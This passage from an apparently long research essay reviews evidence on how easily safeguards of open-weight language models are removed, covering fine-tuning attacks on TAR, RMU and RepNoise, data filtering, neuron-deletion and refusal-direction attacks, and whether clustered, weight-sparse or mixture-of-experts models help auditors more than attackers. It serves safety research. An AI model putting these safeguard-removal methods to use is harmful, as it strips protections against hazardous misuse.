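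λ₁ × (average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

L_TR is low when the attacked model remains uncertain about hazardous text. L_retain is low when the unattacked model still handles harmless text as before. The two λs set how much weight each loss gets.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity version, most of them 500 steps long. The scores below are percentages for Llama-3-8B. Random guessing would score 25%.

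| Defence | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average) | Other subjects before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

Tampering removed almost all of RMU's protection, while most of TAR's remained, but TAR lowered scores on everything else by about 12 points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

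Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then tested these results on the inventors' released models, using only the kinds of attack that the inventors had claimed their defences could resist. An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, which the revised version reduces to hundreds. Qi, Wei and colleagues also tested RepNoise, the defence from *Representation Noising* (2024), which pushes the activations that harmful text produces towards random noise. Its inventors reported that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

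RepNoise and TAR both failed when Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks with different random seeds. The RepNoise evaluation had always used the same order of training examples. When they shuffled the order and ran the attack five times at each of three settings, the most successful run at two of the settings left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. The original TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third recovered a score of about 45%. Over five runs each, all three exceeded 60% at least once. An attacker can repeat an attack as often as necessary and keep the best result, so a security claim should not rest on the average over runs.

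Minor changes in training settings made the attacks on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues found that TAR makes the gradients extremely large in the first few steps, so the attacker's fine-tuning probably damages the model before teaching it anything. More stable settings avoid this damage, and the model regains the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected an earlier version of L_TR for a similar weakness, because it disrupted only the start of the simulated attacks. The version they chose disrupted all 64 steps of the attacks in its training set, but an attacker can choose other attacks.

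One version of TAR failed even without fine-tuning. Its biosecurity score was near 25% in the standard test format but above 45% when the same questions used the model's normal chat format. A second version fixed this but often produced nonsense in reply to questions like "What is microbiology?", and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also complied with general harmful requests more often than the undefended model did in both tests.

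Qi and colleagues suggest that developers should make narrower claims, as manufacturers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is a claim others can test. But even an accurate claim about fine-tuning would not cover other kinds of attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning to raise the attack success rate against fine-tuning defences from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources.

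### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering has done much better, though only for knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in what was filtered out of their training data. A first stage that needed little computing power searched every document for terms from a list related to biological threats, and let more than 90% through without further checks. In one version, the filter dropped every document with two or more of the terms. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and didn't measurably lower the models' scores on unrelated tests.

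The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text soon undid one of those defences but had no effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if they had never learned the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a weakness in the WMDP test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. TAR's score of 45% in chat format is therefore weaker evidence of retained knowledge than its 60% after fine-tuning.

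Filtering fails if someone supplies the missing information. With a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. A second defence, which scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data doesn't work for tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, because a model can pick these up without any precise information. Scientific knowledge, by contrast, comes from a small set of documents that a filter can catch. If they are right, filtering can't replace refusals or remove a bad goal.

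The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Renting the two high-end chips for the 17-hour attack probably costs around a hundred dollars. The main obstacle may be getting suitable text to train on. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they cover only relatively harmless knowledge related to the dangerous kind.

### What is left for modularity to make worse

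If the safeguards of dense models are already this easy to remove, then building a model in modules adds little to what a downloader can do. This argument looks sound for refusals. Six gradient steps on a seven-billion-parameter model take minutes, and an attacker who could delete a refusal block would save only those minutes. Deletion would matter more to people who can't fine-tune, but they can already download a copy whose refusals someone else has removed. AI help with engineering also makes a lack of skill less of a barrier. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that, for an attacker with such help, tamper resistance depends largely on cost.

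The argument also covers unlearning by RMU and probably TAR, but not filtering. An attacker has to supply the knowledge that a filtered model lacks. If a developer instead kept that knowledge in the published model and relied on a separate, readable refusal module, they would be replacing a durable safeguard with a weak one. This is the case in which modularity could do real harm to an open release, and the developer can avoid it by also deleting the part of the model that holds the hazardous knowledge.

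Two gaps in the evidence weaken the argument a little. First, the fine-tuning attacks described above targeted models with at most about eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning larger models costs more, so excision might save an attacker more on those. Second, it is hard to say how much harm a model without safeguards can do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that public documents don't suggest that leading open-weight developers rigorously test their models with the safeguards removed.

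A more serious objection is that the argument depends on how easy refusals are to remove today. If someone found a way to make a dense model's refusals hard to remove, a modular design that made them easy to remove again would be a real loss. Weights also stay in circulation, so a design that developers adopt while refusals are easy to remove may still be in use after that changes. One proposed way to make removal harder is to deliberately spread the safeguard through the model, which is the opposite of modularity.

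### Does spreading a safeguard help?

Two methods from 2026 try this. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate how much removing each neuron would weaken the model's refusals. They then train the model to refuse with the 8,000 most important neurons switched off and a random 15% of the others silenced at each step, so that other neurons have to take over. After training, they switch all the neurons back on.

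Against the strongest attack that deletes safety neurons, the method cut harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 279 out of 313 to 9. The attacked model still did well on ordinary tasks, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain its refusals. However, much of the improvement had little to do with spreading, because plain fine-tuning on refusals, and versions of the method with one of its two disruptions left out, also cut the number to between 21 and 38.

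The defence did badly against a different attack on the same model. This attack removes a single activation direction associated with refusal, and the defence reduced harmful answers only from 299 to 289. This fits what SCALPEL found about abilities, which is that thousands of neurons can share a function that still depends on a few directions. Spreading a function over more neurons therefore need not spread it over more directions. The defence did much better on Llama-3.2-3B, where it reduced harmful answers from 133 to 17.

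*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) updates its list of safety neurons every 200 steps, so that neurons that take over the safety role are targeted too. Attacks that deleted neurons succeeded 81% to 89% of the time on three undefended models and 2% to 4% of the time on the defended ones. With a fixed list, the rate on Llama was 29%. The defence also held when attackers knew about it and repeatedly searched for the neurons that had taken over.

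Gao and colleagues support this with a theorem. Suppose s neurons in a layer carry the safeguard, an attacker can exploit each with probability α, and training has made a share ρ of them dispensable. The chance that at least one is exploitable falls from

1 − (1 − α)^s to 1 − (1 − α)^((1 − ρ)s)

With illustrative values of α = 0.1, s = 50 and ρ = 0.9, it drops from 99.5% to 41%. But the theorem assumes that the neurons fail independently and that the attacker changes only those s neurons, whereas fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network.

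Neither paper's main evaluation includes harmful fine-tuning attacks, although fine-tuning is the cheapest well-documented way to remove a refusal. A safeguard spread through a model, like guards scattered through software, hinders only attackers who have to find it. Fine-tuning doesn't require finding it, so there is no strong reason to expect spreading to help. This would be easy to test by fine-tuning a model with a spread safeguard and an ordinary model on the same harmful examples, and counting the steps until each complies with harmful requests.

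Spreading a safeguard across a model also makes it harder to audit. In the model that Xie and colleagues trained, each round of deletions led the model to use a different set of neurons, across different layers. An auditor would have to find and check several overlapping mechanisms, and finding one sound would be little evidence that the others were. In return for this extra work, the developer would get protection against neuron deletion, which matters little while the same attacker can fine-tune the model.

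## Networks trained to be clustered or weight-sparse

Dense models are easy to alter but hard to interpret. A training method that made them easier to interpret could therefore help auditors a lot while adding little to what downloaders can already do. Researchers have tried two ways of changing a network's connections for this purpose. One discourages connections between groups of neurons, so that the network forms clusters that people might study one at a time. The other keeps most individual weights at zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections to trace.

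### Do ordinary networks have clusters?

In early work, researchers looked for clusters in networks that had not been trained to have them. They treated a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and larger weights as stronger links, and used an algorithm to divide the neurons into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.

A network can look clustered even when its training data has no pattern to learn. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) tests networks trained on random data. Removing most of their weights made them more clustered, but no more so than random networks with the same distribution of weights. A network's clustering is therefore convincing only if it exceeds that of such random networks.

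Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, found that trained networks often contain clusters of neurons. He also tested whether the clusters have a function, using importance and coherence as proxies. A cluster is important if the network performs badly without it, and coherent if its neurons consistently respond to the same features of the input. Some clusters were both, but others were not.

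### Would people understand the parts?

In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan (2020) wanted developers to be able to check, before deploying a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. He hoped to train models to be transparent by adding a term to the training objective that rewards transparency, with little or no loss in performance. He expected this to be easier if the measure of transparency had a simple mathematical definition, and said in the comments that he was working on making networks modular.

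A critic who replied to the post doubted that people would understand the resulting network, because a mathematical definition of modularity makes it easier to optimize but gives no reason to expect the parts to make sense to anyone. The critic compared such a network to a laptop that "fell out of the sky". Manufacturers understand their laptops because they designed the parts and built on earlier models. If a network were trained all at once with a penalty for poor modularity, people would have to work out afterwards what each part was for.

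The critic also estimated that understanding one image classifier had cost roughly 50,000 times as much as training it. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years studying the classifier, worth about $2.5 million in salaries, while training one like it cost about $50. Filan thought that estimates based on this work would be too high, since the researchers had learned what to look for. He also thought that planning was more likely than image recognition to rely on crisp algorithms that people could write down, and that a developer who knew how a module should work could retrain it to match.

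Some early results supported Filan's view. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave each neuron a position in space and penalised long connections during training. On simple tasks, such as computing a formula, the trained networks had modules that people could see in a diagram and match to parts of the formula. But the researchers already knew the formula, so they knew what to look for, whereas an auditor searching for an unknown goal would not.

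### Training for clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested the idea on larger networks. They assign each neuron in two neighbouring layers to a cluster, write Wᵢⱼ for the weight between neuron i in one layer and neuron j in the next, and define clusterability as

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs in the same cluster) ÷ (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs)

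If no weight crosses between clusters, C is 1. With k equal-sized clusters, C is about 1/k for a random network. For example, if a tiny layer has two weights of size 3 inside its clusters and two weights of size 1 between them, then C = (9 + 9) ÷ (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. Because the weights are squared, one large weight between clusters lowers C more than several small ones.

Ordinary networks score badly on this measure. Golechha and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to find the best two-way split it could in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The result was only 0.6, when a random split would give 0.5. They then trained networks to minimise

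L = L_CE − λC

L_CE is the usual prediction error, and λ sets how much clusterability counts. Before training, the researchers arbitrarily cut each layer into four equal blocks to serve as its clusters, because choosing the blocks more carefully had no lasting benefit. Training then determined what went into each cluster.

Clusterability was easy to increase. In Pythia-70m, a small open language model, C for four clusters rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two rounds of fine-tuning. A one-layer model learned a simple arithmetic task perfectly with every component completely clustered. But at least one clustered model, a version of Google's Gemma-1B, did worse on chemistry problems than an unclustered version.

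Golechha and colleagues tested each cluster in two ways. They switched off all the others to see whether it was sufficient for a task, then switched off only that cluster to see whether it was necessary. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster could recognise trucks by itself, and the network recognised them badly without it. Another was good at ships and also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three are pointed at the front.

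An earlier version of the paper presented this as evidence that clusters specialise. The final version adds the same test on a network trained without the penalty, whose four blocks specialised in much the same way. Language models lacked even this specialisation. A single cluster of GPT-2 or Pythia usually couldn't handle a test example alone, whether or not the model had been trained to be clustered, and Gemma's clusters hardly differed in the kinds of chemistry problem they handled. Golechha and colleagues say clusters may specialise at a finer or coarser level than they tested.

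The clustering penalty made circuits smaller. A circuit is the smallest set of a network's parameters that suffices for a given behaviour. Golechha and colleagues looked for the circuit behind each CIFAR-10 class by repeatedly removing connections that didn't contribute. The unclustered network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the clustered network's. This search takes a lot of computation, so the researchers ran it only on simple models.

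They also argue that clustering leaves less room for superposition. If a layer is split into k clusters of n₁ to n_k neurons, the number of nearly perpendicular directions available falls from roughly e^(n₁ + … + n_k) to e^(n₁) + … + e^(n_k), which is far smaller. This holds only if each feature stays within one cluster. But the penalty restricts only the weights, so neurons in separate clusters can still vary together and jointly represent a feature.

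Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, similarly found that on ImageNet-100, a larger set of photographs, the clusterability penalty reduced accuracy and didn't produce clusters with meaningful roles. Making modules compete worked better. For each image, the network keeps only the module that responds most strongly and sets the others to zero. Two extra training terms push each image towards a clear winner and spread the images evenly over the modules. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's, and related classes, such as breeds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict.

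When Rossigneux and Haroun left all the modules switched on during training, the modules still specialised, but they came to depend on each other and did not work on their own. A part of a network can therefore have a recognisable role without being removable. Competition for inputs seems to be what separates functions, and this is closer to a mixture of experts than to a penalty on wiring.

### Looking for a value in one cluster

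Suppose an auditor suspects that a model's advice favours its developer's products, and wants to find the cause. The model has four clusters, and 97% of its squared weight lies inside them. Even so, the auditor might not find the bias by examining the clusters one by one.

The results so far give little reason to expect this to work. The clusters in Gemma didn't separate the topics within chemistry, and a bias of this kind would affect advice on many topics, so every cluster might contribute to it. Nobody has tested a value directly. In the language models, Golechha and colleagues clustered only the layers that process each token separately. They left the attention layers unrestricted, and these move information between tokens. Information can therefore pass from one cluster to another, so finding that one cluster is sound reveals little about what the rest of the network does with its output.

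An attacker looking for refusals in the same model would face the same difficulty. The attacker could switch off each cluster in four quick tests, but removing a quarter of several layers would probably damage many abilities along with the refusals. Training for clusters therefore seems to leave both the auditor's and the attacker's ratios close to 1, except in image classifiers, where circuits are somewhat smaller. The main danger is that a developer might call a model with a high C modular, and an auditor might believe that its functions are as separate as its weights.

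### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the wiring much more drastically. They trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the share of weights allowed to be nonzero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A mixture of experts is not weight-sparse in this sense, because nearly all the weights inside its experts are nonzero.

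Weight-sparse training discourages superposition because a neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept across hundreds of others. Any separation between functions comes from the lack of connections between them, since the training doesn't assign functions to particular places and the network has no blocks or clusters.

To find the circuit behind a behaviour, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They then gave a switch to every neuron and other small component, which they call nodes. When a node is switched off, its activation stays fixed at its average over the training text, whatever the input. A training procedure adjusts the switches to keep as few nodes as possible while holding the error on the task at a chosen level, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability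 of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. They also checked that the circuits were necessary. When they switched off only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task fell severely.

### Two circuits

One of the tasks concerns quotation marks. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The sparse model does this in two steps:

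1. An early layer processes the opening mark. One neuron becomes active for either kind of mark, and so records that a quotation has started. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, a later attention component searches the earlier tokens for the one that activated the first neuron. It copies the second neuron's value from there to the current position, where it makes the matching mark more likely.

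The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough to draw on a whiteboard. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of these are outside the circuit.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Python lists can contain other lists, so the correct number depends on how deeply the list is nested. An attention component averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later one treats a high average as a sign of nesting. From this mechanism, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model use only one. Long nested lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

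This result is useful to an auditor because the circuit shows when the model will fail to count brackets correctly, which tests on ordinary lists would not reveal. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If a dense model costs $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, which would exceed any saving on the audit. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever be among the most capable. They were able to improve both ability and readability by making the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, but they have not yet got past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability.

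Nobody knows how large a circuit for something important would be. In a comment on leogao's post announcing the work, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Even the bracket circuit had some 1,500 connections to the rest of the network once Gao and colleagues counted components they had left out of their simplified account.

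### Small circuits can be misleading

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with sparse models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but Drori found several signs that they didn't describe what the full model was doing.

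In one test, Drori invented a meaningless task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. A good model of English wouldn't do this, yet the pruning procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The corresponding real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning had evidently assembled a new mechanism from the model's parts. In other circuits, some nodes had a clear role after pruning that they didn't have in the full model.

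Another test used sentences with two names, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the next word should be "her". In every sentence used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model also chose the right word 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. Many of those produced circuits that used only the second method, which fails when the genders match.

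An auditor needs to predict what a model will do in situations that nobody has tried. In this example, a small circuit that passed its accuracy test would lead the auditor to predict the opposite of what the model does. The necessity test used by Gao and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it shows that the nodes matter but not that they work together as the circuit suggests.

Drori blames the pruning procedure and thinks sparse training may still be promising. Part of the problem may also come from the replication's choice to set switched-off nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their average. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, but with them the "he" or "she" task needed around 100 nodes. A researcher who replied to the post suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch back on, and accepting a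 circuit only if it still works. This seems a good standard for an audit because it checks directly for relevant parts outside the circuit.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains one behaviour, so an auditor has to know which behaviour to look for. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) starts from the weights instead. For each weight in a sample, it tests whether a short description can predict when that weight matters.

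Their program sets the weight to zero and records the passages where the model's predictions change most. It shows these passages to another language model, which writes up to 100 short computer functions that each pick out certain places in a text. To test a function, the program restores the weight only in the places the function picks out and measures how much of the damage this repairs. It then does the reverse, setting the weight to zero only in those places.

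Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.010. Restoring it only where the function applies cuts the increase to 0.001, which undoes 90% of it. Restoring it only elsewhere cuts the increase to 0.009, which undoes 10%. The score is the lower of 90% and 100% − 10%, so it is 90%. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text. The limit on how much text a function can apply to excludes functions that score well by applying to almost all of it.

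Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to the OpenAI team's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m. They scored each function on the text used to write it, on new text, and on ten further samples. A weight counted as robust only if it passed reliably across the ten samples. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
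|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse models' advantage grows as the test gets stricter. One weight in the OpenAI model matters at the words "import" and "from", which Python uses to load other code, and that description accounts for the weight's entire effect. A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and the program found a separate description for each, such as one-digit or three-digit numbers. The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

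Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights have no robust explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most of a sparse model's parameters are explained if one includes the zeros. This is true, but it makes the model sound better explained than it is, since about 99% of the parameters in the OpenAI model are zeros and do nothing. The zeros do help an auditor by ruling out connections, so an auditor who wants to know what affects a neuron has only a short list of weights to check.

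The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it then does, and they mostly refer to one token or its immediate neighbours. Such a function could detect the word "bomb" but not a request for help with a crime that used only innocent words. If a sparse model had a goal, the weights behind it would probably be among the unexplained ones. The percentages are a lower bound, though, because the functions are limited in form and richer descriptions might explain more.

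### What a small circuit gives an attacker

Testing whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour is already a kind of attack. Gao and colleagues switched off a few nodes in a working model, and the model lost the behaviour that depended on them. If that behaviour were refusal, the test would have removed it, and an attacker could have found the circuit with the same procedure an auditor would use.

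The attacker also has an easier job than the auditor, who needs the circuit to describe the model accurately even in situations that the pruning data didn't cover. Drori's objections are therefore serious for the auditor, but they hardly matter to the attacker, who only needs the deletion to work.

An attacker may need only a small part of the circuit. Changing a single neuron can bypass the safeguards in dense models, and here too it could be enough to cut the small step from recognising a harmful request to declining it. The auditor mainly cares about the recognition, which probably takes a large circuit, perhaps too large for anyone to read.

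But researchers have so far studied behaviours such as closing quotation marks, counting brackets and choosing pronouns. None is a safeguard, and these models are too weak to need any. Deleting a circuit might also damage other abilities that share its nodes, although an attacker could limit this by cutting only the circuit's own connections, such as the nine in the quotation-mark circuit. Safeguards are already easy to remove from far more capable dense models, so a sparse model currently adds practically nothing to the risk.

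The bracket example suggests a different kind of attack that doesn't require the weights. Gao and colleagues learned from a sparse circuit how to write an input that fools the model, and the same input fooled dense models. If an auditor published a circuit for refusal, outside users might learn from it how to word a request that gets past a dense model's refusals, even if they could reach that model only through a chat window. Anderson's argument about openness applies here, because the developer can fix such weaknesses after finding them. The auditor should therefore tell the developer before publishing the circuit.

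### Inspecting a sparse stand-in

A developer could get some of the benefit without deploying a sparse model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with "bridges". Before each layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part translates the other way. Training rewards accurate translation. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of mixed models, which run the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other.

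To test the bridges, the researchers gave the dense model text that had opened with a double quotation mark and was about to close. In the sparse model, they changed the one value that records the type of mark, then translated that change through the bridge into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used models with only four layers.

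If this worked for large models, the auditor could study the sparse stand-in while the public received only the dense model, without the stand-in or the bridges. The published weights would be as easy or hard to attack as before, so the auditor's ratio would improve and the attacker's would stay at 1. Gao and colleagues suggest training such stand-ins only on a narrow subject, such as refusal or deception, to save computing power. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a readable model from scratch a "downside" that the team accepts because the circuits come out so clean.

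The auditor would then be judging one model by examining another. Two models can make the same predictions on ordinary text for different reasons, and a stand-in trained only on examples of refusal may lack a mechanism that the dense model uses elsewhere. The bridges give some protection because they require the two models to match at every layer, not just at the end. But no one has shown that a stand-in would reproduce the dense model's rare behaviours, the kind an auditor would most want to find. A developer would also have to guard the stand-in, since a thief could use it to locate the dense model's safeguards.

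Keeping the stand-in secret may not achieve much if attackers can make their own. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, found a cheap way to get a sparse version of a dense model. They replace each weight matrix W with a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

A row of new units sits between A and B. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and an auditor can switch the units on and off to find circuits, as in a sparse model. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way and then fine-tuned the nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45), and needed 20.6 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion. They also replaced single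 matrices in much larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B. One variant of the method needs no text.

This version is much less sparse than the OpenAI models, with about a third of its weights nonzero, so its circuits are probably harder to read. Yan and colleagues examined six of the most important units for a number-comparison task, and four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. But the method makes audits affordable for models that already exist, and anyone who downloads the weights can use it too.

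It is less clear that attackers would use a sparse version. Yan and colleagues used one of the new units to edit GPT-2 so that it would more strongly prefer "down" to "left" as the opposite of "up". The edit disturbed unrelated answers less than a standard form of fine-tuning did. An edit computed from the dense model's activations worked better still and required no sparse version. This was one edit to one matrix in an old model, but it is consistent with how easily attackers already remove refusals from dense models whose internals they can't interpret.

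## Mixture-of-experts models: are experts easier to read?

Weight-sparse models are fairly readable but need a lot of computing power, whereas developers adopt mixture-of-experts models to save computing power. If experts were also easy to read, auditors would benefit without extra computation, on models that people already use. Researchers disagree about whether experts are easier to read, in large part because teams measured different things.

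### Less superposition in toy models

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues to networks with a router. Each network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense network kept its 20 dimensions in one block, while the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, which means it had the most superposition. The number of features per dimension fell towards one as the number of experts rose.

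Experts can be easier to read because a feature stored in one expert competes only with the other features in that expert, whereas in a dense network any feature can interfere with any other. A dense network also wastes computation if it reserves a neuron for a rare feature, because it has to compute that neuron for every input, while a mixture of experts can skip the neuron whenever its expert isn't used.

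However, the MoE networks stored fewer features and reconstructed the input less accurately than the dense network at every level of feature sparsity. This gap in accuracy shrank as experts were added. All three MoE networks activated 20% or 25% of their experts, so the comparison varies the number of experts but barely varies routing sparsity. Better evidence on routing sparsity comes from even smaller networks with one active expert, where adding experts again reduced superposition.

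Low superposition also doesn't guarantee that an auditor can read any single neuron. Chaudhari and colleagues measured how much features overlap, and two features can be at right angles to each other while both are spread over the same two neurons.

### Probing one neuron at a time

Herbst and colleagues looked at neurons in real language models, using k-sparse probing. This method measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept from only k neurons. Take the concept "this token is a superscript in LaTeX", a typesetting language for mathematics. The steps are:

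1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them superscripts, and run them through the model.
2. Choose a component, which is either one expert or the part of a dense layer that experts would replace. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sent to it.
3. For each neuron j, compute aⱼ = |average activation on superscripts − average activation on other tokens|.
4. Keep the k neurons with the largest aⱼ, and train a classifier on three quarters of the tokens, using those neurons alone.
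5. Score the classifier on the remaining quarter.
6. Repeat for every layer, and for every expert in an MoE model, and report the best score.

If one neuron does almost as well as 64, that neuron tracks the concept by itself. If the score keeps climbing with k, the concept is spread out. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that really are superscripts) with recall (the share of superscripts that the classifier flags):

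F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Herbst and colleagues tested six dense and six MoE models on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 concepts from LaTeX, 20 from computer code and 10 from plain text, such as whether a token contains a digit. The gap was widest with a single neuron, where experts often scored close to the maximum and dense models scored poorly.

Most of the comparisons paired models with similar numbers of active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. An MoE model has many more parameters in total, which might explain its advantage. So Herbst and colleagues also compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about seven billion parameters and uses one billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all seven billion. OLMoE still did clearly better. Among the MoE models, those with sparser routing tended to score higher. Mixtral-8x7B beat comparable dense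 models but did noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose routing is much sparser.

### Would the advantage survive stricter controls?

The sixth step gives MoE models many more chances to do well. The table shows how many components each model offers and how many of the 5,000 tokens each component receives if the router spreads the tokens evenly.

| Model | Routing sparsity | Components to choose from | Tokens per component |
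|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | none | 32 | 5,000 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 1,250 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 0.06 | 6,144 | about 313 |

Even if experts were no cleaner than dense layers, the best of 1,024 scores would tend to beat the best of 32. Small samples make this worse, because a quarter of 313 tokens is only about 78, and some of 6,144 experts will do well on that few by luck. Herbst and colleagues score each classifier on tokens it wasn't trained on, but they describe no third set of tokens for choosing the best one, and without one the best score is biased upwards.

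The router's filtering in the second step may also inflate the scores. Half the tokens are superscripts at the start, but the router may send an expert mostly superscripts. If 90% of an expert's tokens are superscripts, a classifier that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. On the original tokens, its F1 would be 0.67. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they don't describe rebalancing the tokens afterwards. The comparison with OLMo-7B controls for total parameters but not for either of these problems.

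Both problems probably get worse as routing gets sparser, so the trend from Mixtral to Qwen3 is weaker evidence than it looks. A fairer test would choose the best expert on one set of tokens, score it on another, and probe the dense model on the same tokens that expert received. Some of the advantage may well remain, since it appeared in all four concept categories.

An auditor has less reason to object to the filtering, because an auditor with the weights can also see which experts the router selects. A neuron that tracks superscripts only while its expert is active is still useful to someone who knows when the expert is active. But the neuron's apparent consistency is partly due to the router, so it would be wrong to conclude that the neuron has one meaning.

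### Labelling whole experts

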